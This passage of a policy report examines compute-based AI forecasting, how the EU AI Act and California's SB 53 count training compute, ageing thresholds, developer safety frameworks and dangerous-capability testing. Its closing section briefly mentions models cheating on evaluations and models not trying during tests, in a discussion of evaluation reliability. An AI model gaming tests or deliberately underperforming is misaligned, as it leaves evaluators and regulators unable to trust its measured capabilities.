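These figures assume that returns to compute don't diminish. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which the elasticity falls as compute grows, and the delay for the one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 170 times the effective compute with an elasticity of 0.45, but about 2,200 times with an average elasticity of 0.3. The delay rises because the extra factor of 13 takes much longer to achieve when compute is growing slowly.

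The five-year delay depends on a slight bend in the curved version, which the data barely distinguish from the straight one. The curved version explains 97 percent of the variation within model families and the straight one 95 percent, based on 30 data points from only two families.

The baseline's one-week forecast is also probably out of date. If horizons had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached 40 hours in about October 2027. Faisal's article, citing The Information, put models' horizons at roughly a working week in November 2026. This doesn't refute the theory about compute, because the projected slowdown hasn't begun, but the projected delays for month-long tasks are now the more useful part of the work.

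### Combining several indicators

Forecasters can protect themselves against the faults of one measure by using several. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, combines time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI.

Time horizons alone would not show whether anyone's work has sped up, because an agent may pass long, automatically scored tests and still need constant supervision in a real project.

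Coding uplift measures that speedup directly, but only for part of the work. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research as a whole goes only 1.67 times as fast, since the other 60 percent takes as long as before. Uplift can also stay modest while models become able to do whole projects alone, because it measures help given to a person.

Revenue is a useful check on both because customers have to find a model worth paying for, but it also depends on prices and distribution.

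Combining horizons, coding uplift and revenue helps most when their faults differ. Horizons and coding uplift both mainly concern programming, so both could overstate progress if models were improving faster at programming than at other work. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and revenue. None of the three separates the contribution of compute from that of software, so a forecaster who expects a compute slowdown would still need an estimate like Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity.

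### Planning a training run

A developer planning a training run has narrower questions than an economist. The developer wants to know what a run of a given size will produce and whether it is going to plan, and loss is the best measure for both.

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law predicts that a run with 100 times the compute of a small trial will have roughly half the reducible loss. Developers can also use the law to divide the compute budget between parameters and tokens. During the run, loss that stays above the forecast is an early sign of bad data, a poorly chosen setting or faulty hardware. Benchmark accuracy would be a worse guide at this stage because base models trained with more compute often score lower than those trained with less.

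Loss can't tell the developer whether customers will like the finished model. For that decision, the capability boundaries that Zhang and colleagues fitted are more useful, because a developer can read them backwards. If the target score is y, the required pretraining compute is 10^z, where

z = (ln(u/(1 − u)) − a)/β, with u = (y − y₀)/L

The other symbols are the constants of that benchmark's S-shaped curve. When the researchers tested old curves on newer models, the share of models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. The curves can also be updated with less testing. The researchers' method for choosing which models to test recovered nearly the same curves with about 20 percent of the testing budget.

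The estimate describes a very good result with current post-training, so a developer with an average recipe should budget for more compute or expect a lower score. The estimate is also not useful for scores above the curve's ceiling.

### What counts towards the legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter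 Into Force*).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly updates its parameters. The Act's examples are pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also updates the parameters, so it counts, and presumably so does the compute used to generate the model's attempts during that training.

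California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

| Use of compute | EU, 10²⁵ | California, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
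| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not named |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Excluded | Not named |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not named |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Not named |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Excluded | Not named |

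How post-training is counted can decide whether a model crosses the EU threshold. By the rule of thumb used earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, 3 percent below the threshold. The total would stay below it if post-training added less than 0.2 percent, as it did for V3, but would cross it if post-training added 4 percent. Some of V4's post-training may not count, since DeepSeek trained specialist models and then distilled them into the final one, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train teacher models. An outside estimate can't settle a case this close, and even the provider's own figure only has to be accurate to within 30 percent.

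The rule on synthetic data creates an odd incentive to publish that data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A teacher model with 300 billion active parameters wrote 10 trillion tokens for this run, and the developer kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the teacher used another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the developer publishes the synthetic data, the teacher's compute no longer counts and the total falls below the threshold, although the model is unchanged. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

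### Modified models

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that compute, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

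The fraction is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers who adapt a model.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that a small amount of compute makes a small difference. InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2 percent as much compute as its pretraining, yet it greatly improved how well the model followed instructions. A third party doing the same today would be far below the one-third threshold, while reinforcement learning on the scale that Cursor reports, with more compute than the base model's pretraining, would be well above it. So the rule could easily miss a modification that uses little compute but teaches a model something dangerous.

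The original provider has no such exemption. In the Commission's view, everything the provider does after the start of the main pretraining run belongs to the same model, so compute from later updates adds to the total. California's disclosure rule relies on a judgment instead of a fraction. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

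### How a fixed threshold ages

As software improves, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model, so a compute threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should come down. The EU threshold dates from 2023. The table shows how much compute would be needed in 2026, at several rates of software progress, to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years |
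|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10²² FLOP |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The first, third and fourth rates are the low end, centre and high end of Epoch AI's published best guess, and the second is the estimate from pretraining loss. The range is too wide for setting a number in law. The rate in the last row, 50-fold a year, is also hard to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, so at that rate a developer could by now nearly match GPT-4 with less compute than GPT-2 used.

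The right correction also depends on the ability. On four of the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the boundary was stable, so a threshold based on those abilities would have gone out of date slowly. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a threshold based on it would have let through steadily better models. Skill at finding software flaws may behave like mathematics, because a program can check the results of both. If so, a fixed threshold will go out of date fastest for cyberattacks. This is a guess, because none of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous capability.

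The EU also has a reason to raise its threshold. The Act concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Three years of that growth would multiply it by 91, so a threshold meant to pick out only the leading models would have to rise from 10²⁵ to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold meant to track a constant danger would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over the same three years, at the loss-based rate. Both changes are called updating the threshold, but the resulting thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500.

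The practical complaint in Europe is that the threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, it reported, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) nevertheless listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission can change the number and add benchmarks without a new Act.

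California is less flexible. Its Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Lawmakers narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. These changes gave developers more certainty but took away the state's simplest way to regulate a dangerous model trained with less compute.

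### How companies decide when to test

Developers tried to solve the ageing problem in their safety frameworks by counting effective compute, which includes software gains. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

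The time limits were a rough allowance for post-training. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic also informally estimated that post-training enhancements improved efficiency about threefold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites this estimate and multiplies it by 4.5 for compute and 3 for pretraining algorithms, to reach a total of more than 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, post-training accounts for 30 percent of that growth.

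At threefold a year, post-training progress amounts to a factor of 1.7 in six months and would take about 15 months to reach the fourfold trigger on its own. A six-month limit is therefore fairly cautious if the estimate is right. But the estimate was informal, and it covered prompting and scaffolding as well as further training.

Another problem with using effective compute as a trigger is that the measured increase depends on the test. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, InstructGPT's post-training would have passed a fourfold trigger many times over on instruction following but would not have reached it on many other benchmarks. A company has to choose and run tests in the risky domains before it can say how much effective compute has grown there, so using the trigger already requires some capability testing.

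Later frameworks moved towards direct assessment. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped the doubling rule and focused on whether a model reaches defined levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models. Direct assessment already had a role in the early frameworks, which used effective compute only to decide when to test a model and used the test results to decide which safeguards it needed.

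### Compute as a first filter

The best case for compute thresholds holds even if compute doesn't measure danger accurately. Regulators can't examine every model in depth, so they need a simple way to choose which ones to examine. Developers reserve chips long before a large run begins, so they know roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to notify it within two weeks if the total will pass the threshold. Tests can't give a warning this early because there is no model to test before training.

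Nearly all small developers can also tell from a single number that the strictest rules don't apply to them. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but says that a criterion that includes it is currently the most suitable approach.

Some errors in a filter are acceptable if they can be corrected, and the EU has a way to correct each kind. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, using benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't cite safeguards as a reason, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from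 its scientific panel.

The second correction matters more for safety and seems less developed. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating such models. The Commission can designate models without these criteria, but officials may hesitate to do so if they have no settled standard to defend.

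The most serious objection to a filter based on training compute is that it may miss the models regulators most need to see. It works only if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs and smaller runs stay safe long enough for the rules to catch up. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second is doubtful if the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold every year. Epoch AI warns that soon after leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves.

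Distillation makes this worse, since it passes on abilities with little compute and the EU threshold doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Neither threshold counts scaffolding or the compute a model uses when it answers, although extra reasoning tripled V4-Pro's score on the HMMT contest. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. If GPT-5 did use less training compute than GPT-4.5, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

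This objection is convincing against using compute as the only test. It is weaker against using compute to select models for further scrutiny, because it shows that the filter misses some models but doesn't show that it selects the wrong ones. The sensible response is to add other criteria for entering the same category, such as strong results on a few benchmarks that are inexpensive to run, or distillation from a model already in it. The Act allows the Commission to add such benchmarks.

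### Testing dangerous capabilities

A direct test of a model is a better basis than any estimate of its inputs for deciding what its developer must do about it. If the concern is that the model could help someone break into a power company's network, testers should measure how far it gets in a realistic copy of one. The model is equally dangerous whether it learned the skill from more compute, better data or a week of reinforcement learning, so the decision doesn't depend on which of them gets the credit.

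Such a test needs full elicitation, meaning a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. Testers should use good scaffolding and high reasoning effort, and fine-tune the model if an attacker could. Otherwise unfamiliarity with the task could hide a dangerous ability, just as it hid mathematical ability in the base models that Wang and Heckel tested. Unlike a customer, who uses the model as it is, an attacker can change it first, especially if its weights are public.

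The number of attempts a measure allows should also match the threat. If a model writes a working exploit in 1 percent of attempts, an attacker who can run 300 attempts and check each one automatically has a 95 percent chance of at least one success, so the single-attempt score understates the risk. For a dangerous biological procedure, where each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory, the success rate on the first few attempts is more relevant.

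Testing is less reliable when the result is negative. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers used a poor scaffold, or that the model didn't try. The scoring rule can also change the result greatly. METR calculated three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. Developers who run their own tests also have an incentive to stop testing once the result is acceptable, so outside testers need enough access and time to repeat the tests.

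Elicitation also improves after the test. At Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, a model that people still use after two years could perform as if it had nine times the training compute. Testers can allow for this by leaving a margin between the limit and the level they consider dangerous, and by testing again when better elicitation methods appear. For a model with public weights, they have to get the margin right the first time, because the developer can't recall the copies.
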